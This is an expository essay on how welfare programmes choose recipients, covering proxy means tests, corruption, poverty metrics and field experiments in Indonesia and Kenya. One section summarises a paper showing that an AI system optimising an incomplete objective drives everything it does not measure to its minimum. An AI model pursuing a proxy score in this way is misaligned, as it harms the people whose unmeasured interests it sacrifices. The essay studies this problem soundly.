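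The part about governments seems convincing, given what they did with unemployment and deficits. The part about citizens is weaker for a national survey, because one answer among thousands hardly changes the average. It is much stronger for an allocation system, where a person's answer can determine their own payment.

Neither objection rules out asking people how satisfied they are. Frey and Stutzer want governments to use happiness research to inform public debate and compare institutions, and Stutzer later repeated this advice. An agency could follow it by surveying an anonymous sample to estimate how much chronic pain lowers satisfaction, then using the result to set the size of a supplement for everyone diagnosed with it. No respondent could qualify for the supplement by reporting low satisfaction, but applicants would have a reason to seek the diagnosis.

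### Longer lists and corrupt officials

The models so far assume that the agency applies its own rule honestly. *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) models a proxy means test carried out by a corruptible official. Adding poverty indicators makes the test statistically more accurate, but it can also make the rule harder to enforce. If enforcement suffers enough, a test with more indicators selects recipients less accurately than one with fewer.

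Suppose a village official has 100 cards to hand out. Under a short rule, such as having no brick house and no land, honest selection would give 60 cards to poor households. Neighbours can see who breaks the rule, so the official dares to sell only ten cards to better-off families. If the official allocates the other 90 honestly, poor households get 54. A ten-item score, applied honestly, would give poor households 75 cards. But neighbours can't work out anyone's score, so the official sells 40 cards, and poor households get 45 of the remaining 60.

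*Targeting with Agents*, by Niehaus and colleagues, looked for the conditions behind this trade-off in India, where Below Poverty Line cards give households access to subsidised grain and other benefits. Local elected officials assign Below Poverty Line status (Nagavarapu and Sekhri, 2013). Less eligible households paid larger bribes and were less likely to have a card, so the rules had some effect. But both relationships were weak, and violations were widespread. There was little sign that officials were bending the rules to help people whose poverty the official indicators missed, and the cards went to poor households much less reliably than the rules required.

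Bribery was evidently common. Batabyal (2026), in *Bribes, Bureaucracy and the Case for a Universal Basic Income*, cites an earlier survey in Karnataka in which 75% of respondents said they had paid a bribe for a card. The Indian data support the claim that enforcement matters, but they don't directly show that a longer list produced worse results than a shorter one would have, because they don't compare the two.

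An index can still be gamed when it has many indicators, such as the ten in the global MPI or the 57 in Jordan's Takaful algorithm. Software can stop an official from deliberately miscalculating a score, but not from recording an earth floor for a relative whose floor is tiled. Spreading the weight over more indicators reduces what an applicant gains by changing any one of them, but it also gives a corrupt official more entries to falsify and makes the result harder for neighbours to challenge. The best number of indicators therefore depends on who records them and who can check them. Ten indicators that an agency can compare with independent records may be safer than three that only one official has reported.

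Lawson and Spears (2026), in *Redistribution, Rent-Seeking, and the Welfare Effect of a Universal Basic Income*, calibrated a model to Indian data and found that bribery may be enough to make equal payments to everyone the best policy. As Batabyal describes the results, without bribery the best policy in the model was to pay about 63% of the population, but that version couldn't explain why so few of the poorest households had cards. In the version with bribery, the poorest households spend up to 8.3% of their income on bribes and the richest 0.3%. The result strongly supports universal payments where officials sell eligibility, but an agency with one flat to allocate can't divide it among all the applicants.

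### What an optimising system leaves out

A metric can also do harm when everyone is honest, if a system pursues it at the expense of everything else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several things and a machine instructed to increase only some of them. All the things the person values compete for limited resources. The instructions never change, and the machine keeps altering the world to raise its score.

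Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, everything the score omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If something unmeasured were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something measured, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

They point out that this outcome isn't necessarily bad, since the gains might outweigh the losses. A stronger theorem adds two conditions. Roughly, pushing things far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or unacceptable state, and at least one unmeasured thing must be able to fall very low. The person's overall position can then fall below any given level, whichever incomplete objective the machine has.

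Their example is a system that recommends online content. Four things matter equally, and the sum of the squares of their values can't exceed 100. The same model with two things instead of four fits the housing agency, if the system's score counts flats allocated but not how applicants are treated.

| Stage | Flats allocated (measured) | Dignity (unmeasured) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
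| Best point | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Later | 9.5 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| End | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The early changes help because the agency starts with very considerate service and few flats. After the best point, each gain in flats is worth less than the dignity lost, although the score keeps rising. The loss stops at 10 because the square of a negative number also counts towards the limit, so pushing dignity below zero would leave room for fewer flats.

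Protecting dignity can reduce measured output, because private interviews and proper appeals take staff time that could go towards processing more applications. But a polite letter takes no more staff time than a rude one, and the model doesn't predict rude letters. The model also doesn't describe a proxy means test that ranks households once, because that formula doesn't search for ways to change anything. The result is more relevant to a system that can also shorten interviews or close offices, or to a ministry that redesigns its programme every year to reduce the same error rate.

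Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies: keeping the unmeasured things constant and revising the objective regularly. In their model, revision works if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough, and always pursues the things that currently add the most value for the resources they use. Combining the two can lead to the best possible state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises.

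An agency could keep dignity constant by setting a minimum interview time and guaranteeing an appeal, neither of which could be given up for speed. These rules may be safer than adding an exit survey to the system's objective, since staff could learn to give the survey only to satisfied people. But someone still has to notice when treatment gets worse in ways the rules don't cover. Rejected applicants are often best placed to notice, and a survey of people who receive payments would leave them out.

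## Household surveys: whether different metrics pick the same people

Among the four invented households, a different one came first on each of the consumption, satisfaction and deprivation scores, but invented numbers can be chosen to give any result. If the same real families counted as poor on every metric, an agency could use the cheapest one and ignore most of the philosophical dispute. Researchers can check whether they do by applying several metrics to the same households.

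### India and Peru

Franco and colleagues compared two measures of poverty using survey data from India and Peru in 2002. They counted people as poor in money terms if they lived below the national poverty line, and as poor in capabilities if they lacked a basic functioning, such as being able to read. The table shows how many of the people who were poor in capabilities lived above the poverty line.

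| Group | Above the line in India | Above the line in Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Children not in school | 43% | 32% |
| Illiterate adults | 60% | 37% |
| Undernourished children | 53% | 21% |
| Adults reporting a chronic illness | 63% | 55% |

An agency that paid everyone below India's monetary poverty line would have missed 60% of illiterate adults. Paying the same number of people at random would have missed about 62%, the share of the population living above the line. The comparison is rough, since adults may be less likely than children to live in poor households, but it suggests that monetary poverty barely predicted which adults were illiterate. It was a much better predictor of which children were undernourished in Peru, where only 21% of undernourished children lived above the poverty line, compared with 46% of the whole population.

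Moving the poverty line would not have helped much. In India, 33% of adults in the richest tenth and 64% in the poorest tenth were illiterate, so a higher line would also have brought in many literate people. A cash programme might reasonably ignore adult literacy because it depends on whether people went to school decades ago, but that reason doesn't apply to a child who is hungry now.

Asking people whether they were poor identified a third set of people. In rural Peru, 42% of those below the poverty line did not consider themselves poor, and 29% of those who considered themselves poor were above it. Some of the 42% may have got used to hardship, as Sen would suspect. Others may have had land or relatives not reflected in the income figures. The percentages can't separate the two explanations.

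### Money and the multidimensional index

*Monetary and Multidimensional Poverty* (Evans, Nogales and Robson, 2020) compared rates of monetary poverty with rates of poverty under the global MPI across 90 countries. The two rates were correlated overall, but the correlation broke down among the poorer countries. Household data from Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador, Ethiopia, Ghana and Uganda also showed important mismatches between the people each measure identified as poor, especially in the poorer countries.

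Mismatches between metrics can have several ordinary causes. A family with little money may still have schooling and clean water if the government provides them free. Consumption can fall within a month, while an adult's years of schooling stay the same. Errors in measuring consumption can also cause mismatches, as can cutoffs. With a poverty line of $3 a day, a family on $2.99 counts as poor and one on $3.01 doesn't, though they live in much the same way. An agency needn't worry much about mismatches this close to the cutoff, but the illiterate adults in India's richest tenth were far above the poverty line.

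One response is to include money in the index. *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure* (Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a World Bank index that gives a third of the weight to consumption or income, a third to education and a third to water, sanitation and electricity. A household counts as poor if its deprivations add up to at least a third, so anyone living on less than $3 a day is included. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of people the index counts as poor whom a $3 line would miss.

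| Region | Poor by the $3 line | Poor by the World Bank index | Share of the index's poor who live above $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 49.2% | 59.9% | 18% |
| South Asia | 5.3% | 16.4% | 68% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3.9% | 4.5% | 13% |
| All 100 economies | 11.2% | 16.7% | 33% |

In South Asia most of the difference comes from poor sanitation and adults who never finished primary school. The figures cover only part of the world, and China is missing because the World Bank has no recent data for it on all the indicators. They also can't show how many people live below $3 but lack nothing else, since the index counts everyone below $3 as poor. Evans and colleagues built a similar index for their six countries and found that the choice of monetary line still affected which other deprivations were found among the people counted as poor.

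The global MPI includes no monetary measure. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports 1.2 billion poor people, 51.5 million more than the previous count. The new count uses new surveys from 13 countries, so the increase may not reflect changes in a single year. Just over half of the poor (616 million) live in sub-Saharan Africa, and just over half (617 million) are children, with every child in a poor household counted as poor.

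### Inside the household

Households like B, which consumes $4.10 per person per day and has an undernourished child, seem to have been common in Africa. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle found that about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children in sub-Saharan Africa lived outside the poorest fifth of households, and about half lived outside the poorest two-fifths. If household wealth were unrelated to nutrition, these figures would have been 80% and 60%. A programme for the poorest fifth would therefore reach only slightly more undernourished people than a lottery with the same number of places.

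Unequal sharing within households is one reason different metrics can pick different people. *Monetary and Multidimensional Child Poverty* (Roelen, 2017) notes that monetary measures depend on assumptions about how a household divides what it has, which matters most for children because they rely on others for their basic needs. Disease is another reason. A child with repeated diarrhoea can lose weight in a house with plenty of food, and perfect data on how the family shares its meals wouldn't identify that child.

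The MPI does better in one respect, because a single undernourished member makes the whole household count as deprived in nutrition. But nutrition has only a sixth of the total weight, and a household is classed as poor only if its deprivations add up to at least a third, so a family whose only deprivation is an undernourished child is not poor by the index. An agency whose purpose is to feed children would do better to measure their weight directly. It would also have to make sure the children got the food, which paying the head of the household doesn't guarantee.

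### Six ways to choose in Burkina Faso

In 2009 a health insurer in north-western Burkina Faso offered half-price cover to the poorest fifth of households in each community and let the communities decide which households those were. Each community held a public meeting to discuss what poverty meant and elected three informants, who separately ranked every household. A fixed rule then combined their rankings.

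In *Decentralized versus Statistical Targeting of Anti-Poverty Programs*, Schleicher, Souares and colleagues (2016) worked out which households five common formulas would have chosen instead. They used survey data on 561 households in 35 villages and 22 urban neighbourhoods, and counted those with the lowest spending as the ones that should have been chosen. The table gives exclusion errors, the share of these lowest-spending households that each method missed.

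| Method | Villages | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test with weights fitted to spending | 30% | 22% |
| Asset index | 46% | 54% |
| India's Below the Poverty Line scorecard | 54% | 50% |
| Community ranking | 56% | 46% |
| Modified MPI | 62% | 68% |
| Poverty Scorecard Index, a short questionnaire | 69% | 74% |
| Choosing at random | 74% | 76% |

The proxy means test probably looks better here than it would in a real programme, because Schleicher and colleagues appear to have tested it on the same households they used to fit its weights. With 44 variables and only 349 village households, a formula can match accidents of the sample that won't recur elsewhere. The study also judged the test against a narrow measure of spending, which counted only what the head of the household had bought in the past month and left out durable goods and anything the family produced for itself. Most villagers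 farmed, so a family that grew its own food could look poor.

The MPI was at a disadvantage because the survey had no data on nutrition or child deaths, so its whole health dimension relied on a question about severe illness in the past month. Schleicher and colleagues also point out that the MPI is meant to measure a different kind of poverty. They included it because some of its supporters had suggested using the method to select recipients.

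Much of the difference between methods came from fitting the weights to spending. When the researchers kept the short questionnaire's nine indicators but refitted their weights to spending, the share of all households it misclassified fell from 35% to 21% in the villages and 18% in the town. Refitting the MPI's weights reduced its share from 32% to 28% in the villages and 25% in the town. The refitted formulas predicted spending better, but that doesn't mean they were better at finding people who lacked clean water or schooling.

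The methods would rank very differently under another standard. Each method chose the same number of households in each community, so the overlap between any two lists is the same whichever one counts as correct. If the community ranking is the standard, perfect spending data misses 56% of the poor households in the villages and 46% in the town. If the modified MPI is the standard, it misses 62% in the villages and 68% in the town. The communities had some reason to disagree with the spending figures, because their criteria for poverty included not having enough food and being unable to solve one's own problems, which sound more like capabilities than like a monthly budget.

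Cost also affects which method is best. The community rankings cost $2,373 in total, while a proxy means test would have cost $83,713 if the insurer had needed to collect all the data. Even with household spending as the metric, the test was worth its cost only for benefits above about $68 per household in the villages or $90 in the town. The discount was worth about $1.28, less than the $2.07 that community ranking cost for each household chosen.

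Larger samples give less encouraging results for proxy means tests. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle found that a basic test missed about 72% of poor people on average across nine African countries. They also simulated a programme with enough money to end poverty if it had perfect information. Neither the basic test nor the improved versions brought the poverty rate below about three-quarters of its starting level. Paying everyone, or choosing households by a simple demographic scorecard, did about as well. These results judge the test only by consumption, which it is designed to predict.

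### Predicting poverty from phone records

During the pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people quickly but had no register of who they were. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped it use phone records. They surveyed a sample of people about their living standards, trained a model to predict the answers from their phone use, and applied it to other subscribers. In 2022 they reported that this method reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic methods the government was considering. It would have increased these errors by 9% to 35% compared with a full household register.

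In Bangladesh, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared phone records with a proxy means test and community nominations, judging each against detailed consumption surveys of about 5,000 households. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but it requires someone to visit every household. Adding another subscriber to a phone-based system costs very little once the phone companies have shared their data, so phone records were the most cost-effective option for a national programme that had to screen very large numbers of people.

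Satellite images have a similar trade-off. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that reducing poverty in Togo would cost 18% more if satellite images were used in place of household survey answers. A government without a register may find that extra cost acceptable. People without phones are a harder problem for phone-based selection, because they may be among the poorest and the model has no data on them.

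A more accurate model of this kind would still estimate only consumption. In the four-household example, phone records might show that D's income had fallen after the father's injury, which the proxy means test missed. But even if the model predicted consumption perfectly, D, at $3.10, would rank behind C, at $2.60, and the father's pain would not affect the ranking. B, with its undernourished child, would rank last. Researchers could instead train a model to predict undernutrition or disability if they had good data on either and phone use was related to it, but someone would first have to decide that the programme should look for these.

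### Better predictions or more places

An agency with some extra money could improve its predictions, or it could help more people with the ones it has. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two by the share of people in need whom a programme reaches. They define a prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from serving a few more people ÷ gain from slightly better predictions

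Suppose a fifth of the population is in need, the programme can serve a fifth, and its formula explains 25% of the variation in need. In the simplest model, where need and prediction errors follow bell curves, the programme reaches 44% of the people in need. If the formula explained 35% of the variation, it would reach 49%. If the programme instead kept the old formula and served 30% of the population, it would reach 58%. The extra places raise coverage about 2.5 times as much as the better formula does, so they are better value unless they cost more than about 2.5 times as much.

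Extra places matter even more when a programme is small. If it can serve only 2% of the population, the same formula picks people who are clearly badly off, and about two-thirds of them are in need. The programme then reaches 7% of everyone in need. Perfect predictions would raise that figure only to 10%, because there aren't enough places. Doubling the places and keeping the imperfect formula would raise it to 12%.

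Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, under fairly ordinary conditions, adding one percentage point of places helps more than explaining one more percentage point of the variation. The formula must explain between 15% and 85% of the variation, the group in need must be between 3% and 50% of the population, and there must be no more places than people in need. Better predictions matter most when the formula explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and there are as many places as people in need.

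They then tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment. Their model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. To reach three-quarters of the people at highest risk, an employment office would have had to offer support to about 40% of jobseekers. Switching to a decision tree with at most four questions per person reduced the share of high-risk people reached by only 1% to 8%. The tree fits on one sheet of paper, so a caseworker could explain it to someone who had been turned down. For many agencies, that would be worth the small loss of accuracy.

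This analysis treats serving someone who isn't in need as harmless. That is reasonable for a conversation with a caseworker but less so for a cash payment, which costs the agency the same whoever receives it.

The 2026 paper by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues adds costs and lets the planner vary more than two things. It introduces the welfare surface, on which each point is a possible programme, for example one that surveys 20% of households and pays 5%. The height of each point is the most good that programme could do with the best selection rule. A planner calculates it by simulating each programme with survey data. The slope in each direction is the benefit of slightly more of one thing, such as surveys or payments. At the best design for a given budget, an extra dollar does the same amount of good whichever thing it is spent on.

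Ethiopia has 27.3 million households. Surveying 20% of them at $13 each costs about $71 million, and paying 5% of them $100 each costs about $137 million (all in purchasing-power terms). Surveying another 1% of households would cost $3.5 million, and paying another 1% would cost $27.3 million, nearly eight times as much. When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, paying another 1% also did about eight times as much good as surveying another 1%. The programme's budget was therefore already well divided by that measure, and any increase should have been split between surveys and payments. When poorer recipients were given extra weight, a new programme should have spent much of its first money on surveys.

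The researchers also used the weighted version to study the tradeoff between the number of payments and their size, with surveys fixed at 20% of households. With a small budget, the best plan was to make larger payments to fewer households. As the budget grew, the best plan switched abruptly at a certain point to smaller payments for many more households. The switch disappeared when the planner could also change the number of surveys, so it can't be assumed to be a general rule.

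In a new German case, the researchers divided the information about jobseekers into five groups and added them one at a time. Records of people's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the benefit. The costs of linking the records were unknown, but if each group cost as much as serving another 5% of jobseekers, the first was clearly worth having when capacity was low, while the later ones added little for their cost.

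These calculations start from a definition of need and measure how well a programme meets that need, so they don't directly estimate the value of a better metric. If need means low consumption, a question about back pain helps only as far as it improves the prediction of consumption. An agency that suspects its definition is wrong could recalculate the surface with another one, as the researchers did when they gave more weight to the poorest, and see whether the best plan changes.

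Even without settling the definition, an agency can make its choice of metric matter less by covering more households. With one place, it would choose a different household under each of the three metrics. With three places, it would choose A, C and D under either consumption or satisfaction, and A, B and C under the deprivation score. A and C get help whichever metric the agency uses, but if the budget stays the same, each household receives a third as much. Where most people are poor, paying everyone may not cost much more than selecting recipients. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* finds that in some of the poorest countries, universal payments would cost little more than the best selective ones.

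## Field experiments: whom to help, and whether people game the test

Household surveys can show which families each metric would select, but not whether neighbours would accept the selection, how much good the money would do, or whether families would change their answers once a payment depended on them. Researchers can answer some of these questions with experiments that randomly assign people or places to different treatments and compare the results. Two such experiments took place in Indonesia and two in Kenya.

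### Formulas and village meetings in Indonesia

Indonesia needed a better way to choose who received cash aid. In 2005 it launched a programme that paid about $10 a month to some 20 million households. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money went to households that weren't poor, and that the programme missed 47% of poor households. People protested about the lists of recipients, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in the programme.

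Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010), in *Targeting the Poor*, describe an experiment that they designed with the national statistics bureau to address both the errors and the anger. They picked one neighbourhood, with 54 households on average, in each of 640 villages. Selected households would receive a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a labourer's daily wage. The researchers fixed the number of payments in each neighbourhood in advance and varied only the method of selection:

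- In a third of the neighbourhoods, officials visited every household, recorded 49 indicators such as wall type and ownership of a motorbike, and ranked households with a proxy means test.
- In another third, residents ranked everyone from richest to poorest at a meeting. On average, 45% of households attended.
- In the remaining third, residents first ranked everyone, and officials then applied the proxy means test to a shorter list based on the ranking.

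The researchers had already measured the consumption of a sample of households, so they could check whether each method correctly classified them as above or below a line of $2 per person per day. The proxy means test misclassified about 30% of households, and the other two methods about 33%. Most of the difference came from households near the $2 line. Communities did at least as well as the proxy means test at finding people who lived on less than $1 a day.

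This gap is much smaller than the one between the same two methods in Burkina Faso. The two studies define errors differently, but the Indonesian test was also fairer because the government had fitted its formula to earlier surveys of other households.

To test whether village leaders steer payments to their relatives, the researchers invited only local leaders to half of the meetings and everyone to the other half. The error rates were the same. Households connected to leaders were less likely to get onto the list at the meetings than under the formula, whatever their income. The sum mattered to people. In 2008, more than twenty died in a crush when a wealthy Indonesian offered the same amount to anyone who came. Still, leaders may behave differently when a place on the list is worth $10 every month.

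Tiredness was a bigger problem. The researchers randomised the order in which residents discussed households at each meeting. Residents ranked the first households more accurately than the formula did, but their accuracy fell as the meeting went on. An agency could probably improve the results by holding several short meetings.

### What villagers meant by poverty

Residents at the meetings could have departed from the consumption figures because they didn't know how much their neighbours consumed, or because they also cared about other things. In the researchers' notation, the government values a household's position as *u*(*c*), where *c* is consumption, while the community may value it as *u*(*c*, *X*), where *X* includes factors such as earning capacity and the number of dependants.

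The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. Before the meetings, the researchers had asked people to rank some of their neighbours privately and to rate their own household's welfare. The meetings' rankings agreed with both sets of answers better than the formula's rankings did. People's self-ratings also matched their neighbours' private rankings more closely than they matched their own measured consumption. People presumably know how much they consume, so ignorance can't easily explain this.

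Neighbours also knew things about consumption that the formula missed, since their private rankings helped to predict it even after the researchers had accounted for all 49 indicators. When a widowed household and a typical one consumed the same amount, villagers tended to rank the widowed household as poorer. They seem to have given extra weight to earning capacity.

A capability theorist can cite this result, because a widow may eat as well as her neighbours this month but be much less able to keep doing so, and the villagers ranked her as worse off for that reason. A welfarist can cite the agreement between the villagers' rankings and how people rated their own welfare. A defender of resources might answer that earning capacity predicts consumption over the next few years. The experiment can't settle which interpretation is right, because it didn't measure what people were able to do.

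Residents were much happier with the meetings than with the formula. They put 60% fewer complaints in the comment box, suggested fewer changes to the list and reported greater satisfaction with the process. Officials also had less trouble handing out the money. This could be because the lists matched the local idea of poverty or because residents helped draw them up, and the design doesn't separate these explanations. High average satisfaction also doesn't show that a meeting treated an unpopular family fairly, a concern close to Nussbaum's about leaving entitlements to local opinion.

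The result may not hold everywhere. In a later experiment in Niger, people who received nothing thought formulas were more legitimate than community selection, which suffered from manipulation and poor information. An agency that wants people to accept its list should probably test the method locally before assuming they prefer a community meeting.

### Helping the poorest or those who gain most

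All three Indonesian methods tried to find the people who were worst off. But a payment might do more for someone slightly better off, such as a trader who has customers but no money for stock. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using a programme run by GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded.

GiveDirectly offered money to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages in western Kenya. Each household received about $1,000, or 75% of an average household's annual spending, in three instalments. Similar households in the other villages received nothing. The researchers interviewed people between 9 and 31 months after the payments were due to start, and analysed 4,749 eligible households.

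Nobody can observe the same family both with and without the money, so the researchers had to predict one of the two outcomes. They used 16 traits that an ordinary proxy means test might include, such as household size, livestock and whether the respondent was a widow. To predict gains, they used a causal forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree splits households by their traits to find groups where the difference between paid and unpaid households is unusually large or small.

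A flexible method like this can fit coincidences as if they were patterns, so the researchers divided the sample into five parts and made predictions for each part with a model built from the other four. They repeated this 150 times with different divisions. To check the predictions, they compared the actual consumption of paid and unpaid households in each predicted group. The households selected by ordinary regression gained less than half of what it had predicted, so an agency using it would have greatly overestimated its programme's benefits.

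The researchers then defined two groups. The most deprived half contained the households predicted to have the lowest consumption per person without the money, and the most impacted half contained those predicted to gain the most total consumption from it. Only about a quarter of the households in the most deprived half were also in the most impacted half.

In the working paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) reported that consumption per person was 45% lower in the most deprived half than in the most impacted half, and that the payments raised consumption 64% more there. The ratio of gains is the same in the published results, where household consumption rose by about $405 a year in the most impacted half and $247 in the most deprived half, adjusted for local prices.

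The difference in gains is much less certain than the difference in poverty. When the researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the predictors, the difference in gains fell from $158 to $89 a year. Its 95% confidence interval ranged from a $241 advantage for the most impacted half to a $65 advantage for the most deprived half. The difference in consumption per person stayed at about $400, with a narrow interval.

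### Choosing between P and Q

Suppose an agency can pay only one of two people. Without the payment, P would consume $40 a month and Q would consume $70. P is poorer, but the payment would raise Q's consumption by $25 and P's by only $10, perhaps because Q has a market stall.

The agency needs a social welfare function, which converts each person's consumption into a value and adds up the values. The table shows how much each payment would add to the total under three such functions.

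| Value of consuming *c* | Added by paying P | Added by paying Q | Who gets the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 10 | 25 | Q |
| ln *c* | ln(50/40) = 0.223 | ln(95/70) = 0.305 | Q |
| −1/*c* | 1/40 − 1/50 = 0.0050 | 1/70 − 1/95 = 0.0038 | P |

Under the logarithm, a small amount of extra money counts twice as much for someone who consumes half as much. Under −1/*c* it counts four times as much, which is enough to outweigh Q's larger gain. If it counted about 2.9 times as much, the two payments would be almost equally valuable. Even if the agency knows everything about P and Q's consumption, it can't know whom to pay until it decides how much priority to give poorer people.

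The formula that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used for Ethiopia gives poorer households even more weight, so it would strongly favour P. Any formula that gives extra weight to the poor would favour P if both gained the same amount, so the conflict arises only because Q gains more.

### How much weight the poorest need

For their main results, the Kenyan researchers used a different formula:

*W*(*y*) = (1 − *e*^(−*αy*)) / *α*

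Here *y* is consumption per person, and a larger *α* gives more weight to poorer people. When *α* is zero, the formula is simply *W*(*y*) = *y*. If a household has *n* members and would gain *Δ* in total, then paying it adds

*n* × [*W*(*y* + *Δ*/*n*) − *W*(*y*)]

Economists often use this formula to describe how people feel about risk. Someone with an *α* of 0.001 would accept a guaranteed $49 instead of a 50% chance of $100, while someone with an *α* of 0.015 would accept $33. An earlier laboratory study in Nairobi had estimated an average *α* of about 0.001.

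The table gives the published results for a planner who can pay half of the households. The second column compares the value of a small gain to someone living on $500 a year with its value to someone living on $900, which are roughly the averages for the two halves.

| *α* | Value of an extra dollar at $500, compared with $900 | Share of the most deprived half selected | Share of the most impacted half selected |
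|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 26% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 times | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 20 times | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 400 times | 96% | 29% |

With the Nairobi estimate, the planner picks a mixture that leans towards the households that gain most. By the third row, the planner pays nearly all of the most deprived half. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that selecting only by deprivation is unattractive here unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". The second column supports that description of the last row, because it shows that the planner would consider it an improvement to take $100 from the person on $900 to give $1 to the person on $500.

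In the working paper, even a planner with an *α* of 0.015 would give 64% of the places to households outside the most deprived half, but that figure fell to 4% in the published version. The general conclusion still holds for moderate values of *α*, but a reader who relies on the working paper would think it holds for a much more egalitarian planner than it does.

The researchers also tried −1/*c*, the formula that favours P over Q, after adding a constant to everyone's predicted consumption to avoid negative or very small values. It selected 53% of the most deprived half and 68% of the most impacted half. So a formula can favour P in one comparison and still select many households like Q in a real population, where incomes and gains vary in many ways.

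The Nairobi estimate is a doubtful guide to fairness because it describes how people gamble with their own money, and someone who is relaxed about a bet might still think that the poorest should come first. The researchers accept that a planner may want to redistribute more than people's attitudes to risk imply, so they tried a range of values. An agency can use the experiment to see how each value of *α* would affect its list, but not to decide which value to choose.

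### Large families and widows

Household size was by far the best predictor of both poverty and gains. Households in the most impacted half had six members on average, and those in the most deprived half had three. Every household received the same amount, but the larger gain in the most impacted half was shared among twice as many people. Dividing the average gains by these sizes gives about $67 a year per person in the most impacted half and $83 in the most deprived half. Counting the whole household's gain makes sense when a payment costs the agency the same whatever the family's size, but a larger household gain doesn't mean that each person benefited more.

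The results for food were similar. The researchers built an index from questions such as how many days people had skipped meals or gone to bed hungry. The most deprived households benefited about as much as the most impacted ones on this index. The most impacted gained nearly twice as much in the total value of the food they ate, though this difference was also uncertain. The researchers prefer the total because the same improvement in the index helps more people in a large family. An agency trying to prevent hunger could keep the questions about missed meals and multiply the improvement by the number of people affected.

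Widows made up 36% of respondents in the most deprived half and 12% in the most impacted half. Haushofer and colleagues warn that selecting people by their expected gains may deepen inequalities, because people who face discrimination or have few working adults at home may be less able to benefit from a grant. They suggest that such households may need larger payments, longer support, or other kinds of help.

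Sen's argument about the disabled person A applies here. A planner who selects by impact may pass over a widow because she gets less out of each dollar. Giving extra weight to low consumption helps her only if her consumption is low enough. A capability theorist would say that her difficulty in turning money into a better life strengthens her claim to aid.

Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues considered this possibility in the research plan they registered for the Kenyan study in 2017. They wrote that some households may be poor because of heavy debts, and so less able to turn a transfer into better nutrition. Debt would then be a conversion factor, and a causal forest could help find the households it affects. An agency could use the same prediction to offer them debt relief as well as cash.

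One way to protect widows is to give them extra weight directly. The Kenyan researchers estimated weights from the Indonesian village rankings, which implied that a household headed by a widow should count 47% to 60% more than an otherwise similar household. Applying such weights in Kenya, with an *α* of 0.001, raised the share of the most deprived half selected from 54% to 59% and lowered the share of the most impacted half from 68% to 61%. The change is modest, and it applies Indonesian villagers' values to a decision about Kenyans. But it shows how a formula can reflect a community's judgement without a meeting about each household.

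A footnote in the working paper, citing Sen, says that the results might differ if the researchers had looked at capabilities. The difference could be large. A widow who spends her grant on treatment for a bad hip may consume no more of anything else than before, but be able to walk to the market and visit her sister. The study measured consumption, assets, income and food security, so she might appear to have hardly benefited. To measure capabilities, researchers would have to ask what people could and couldn't do before the payment, and ask again afterward.

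The study compared only households that already had thatched roofs, and followed them for less than three years after a large one-off grant. Monthly food money might benefit different people. The grants also raised economic activity among neighbours, but the design can't show whether some recipients' spending helped their neighbours more than other recipients' spending did.

### Hiding televisions from the survey

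A family that wants to look poor can avoid buying a television, or buy one and deny having it. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) separated these two responses in a nationwide experiment in Indonesia.

In 2015 the government sent staff to 25 million households to update the data it uses to select recipients of benefits. The researchers worked with it to add two questions, which varied at random across the country's 34 provinces. One was about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and the other was about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet. Officials held meetings to explain that the census would help decide who received benefits, but they kept the formula secret. The formula never used the new questions, so the answers couldn't affect who got money. Because the public couldn't know this, people had a reason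 to worry that owning a television would count against them.

In a separate national survey about six months later, households in provinces where the census had included a question about televisions were 15% less likely to report having a flat-screen one. About 11% of Indonesian households owned one, so the difference was fewer than two households in every hundred. The difference had disappeared a year later. The researchers found no similar effect for SIM cards, toilets or rooms.

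The researchers found no fall in television sales in the provinces with the television question, using figures from a market research firm whose retailers covered 85% to 90% of the market for large flat screens. They estimate that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership was due to underreporting rather than a real fall in ownership. Phone companies' records also showed no fall in SIM cards, though this estimate was less precise.

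This is fairly reassuring for agencies that use long lists of belongings. If Indonesian households had fully understood the proxy means test and responded to it, the loss of benefits would have worked like a tax of about 15% on consumption. People seem to have found it easier to lie about their belongings than to go without them. The incentive to go without was probably also weaker because the formula was secret and could include many items. People may respond differently when everyone knows that one visible item matters, as householders in England and Scotland did when they boarded up windows to avoid a tax on them.

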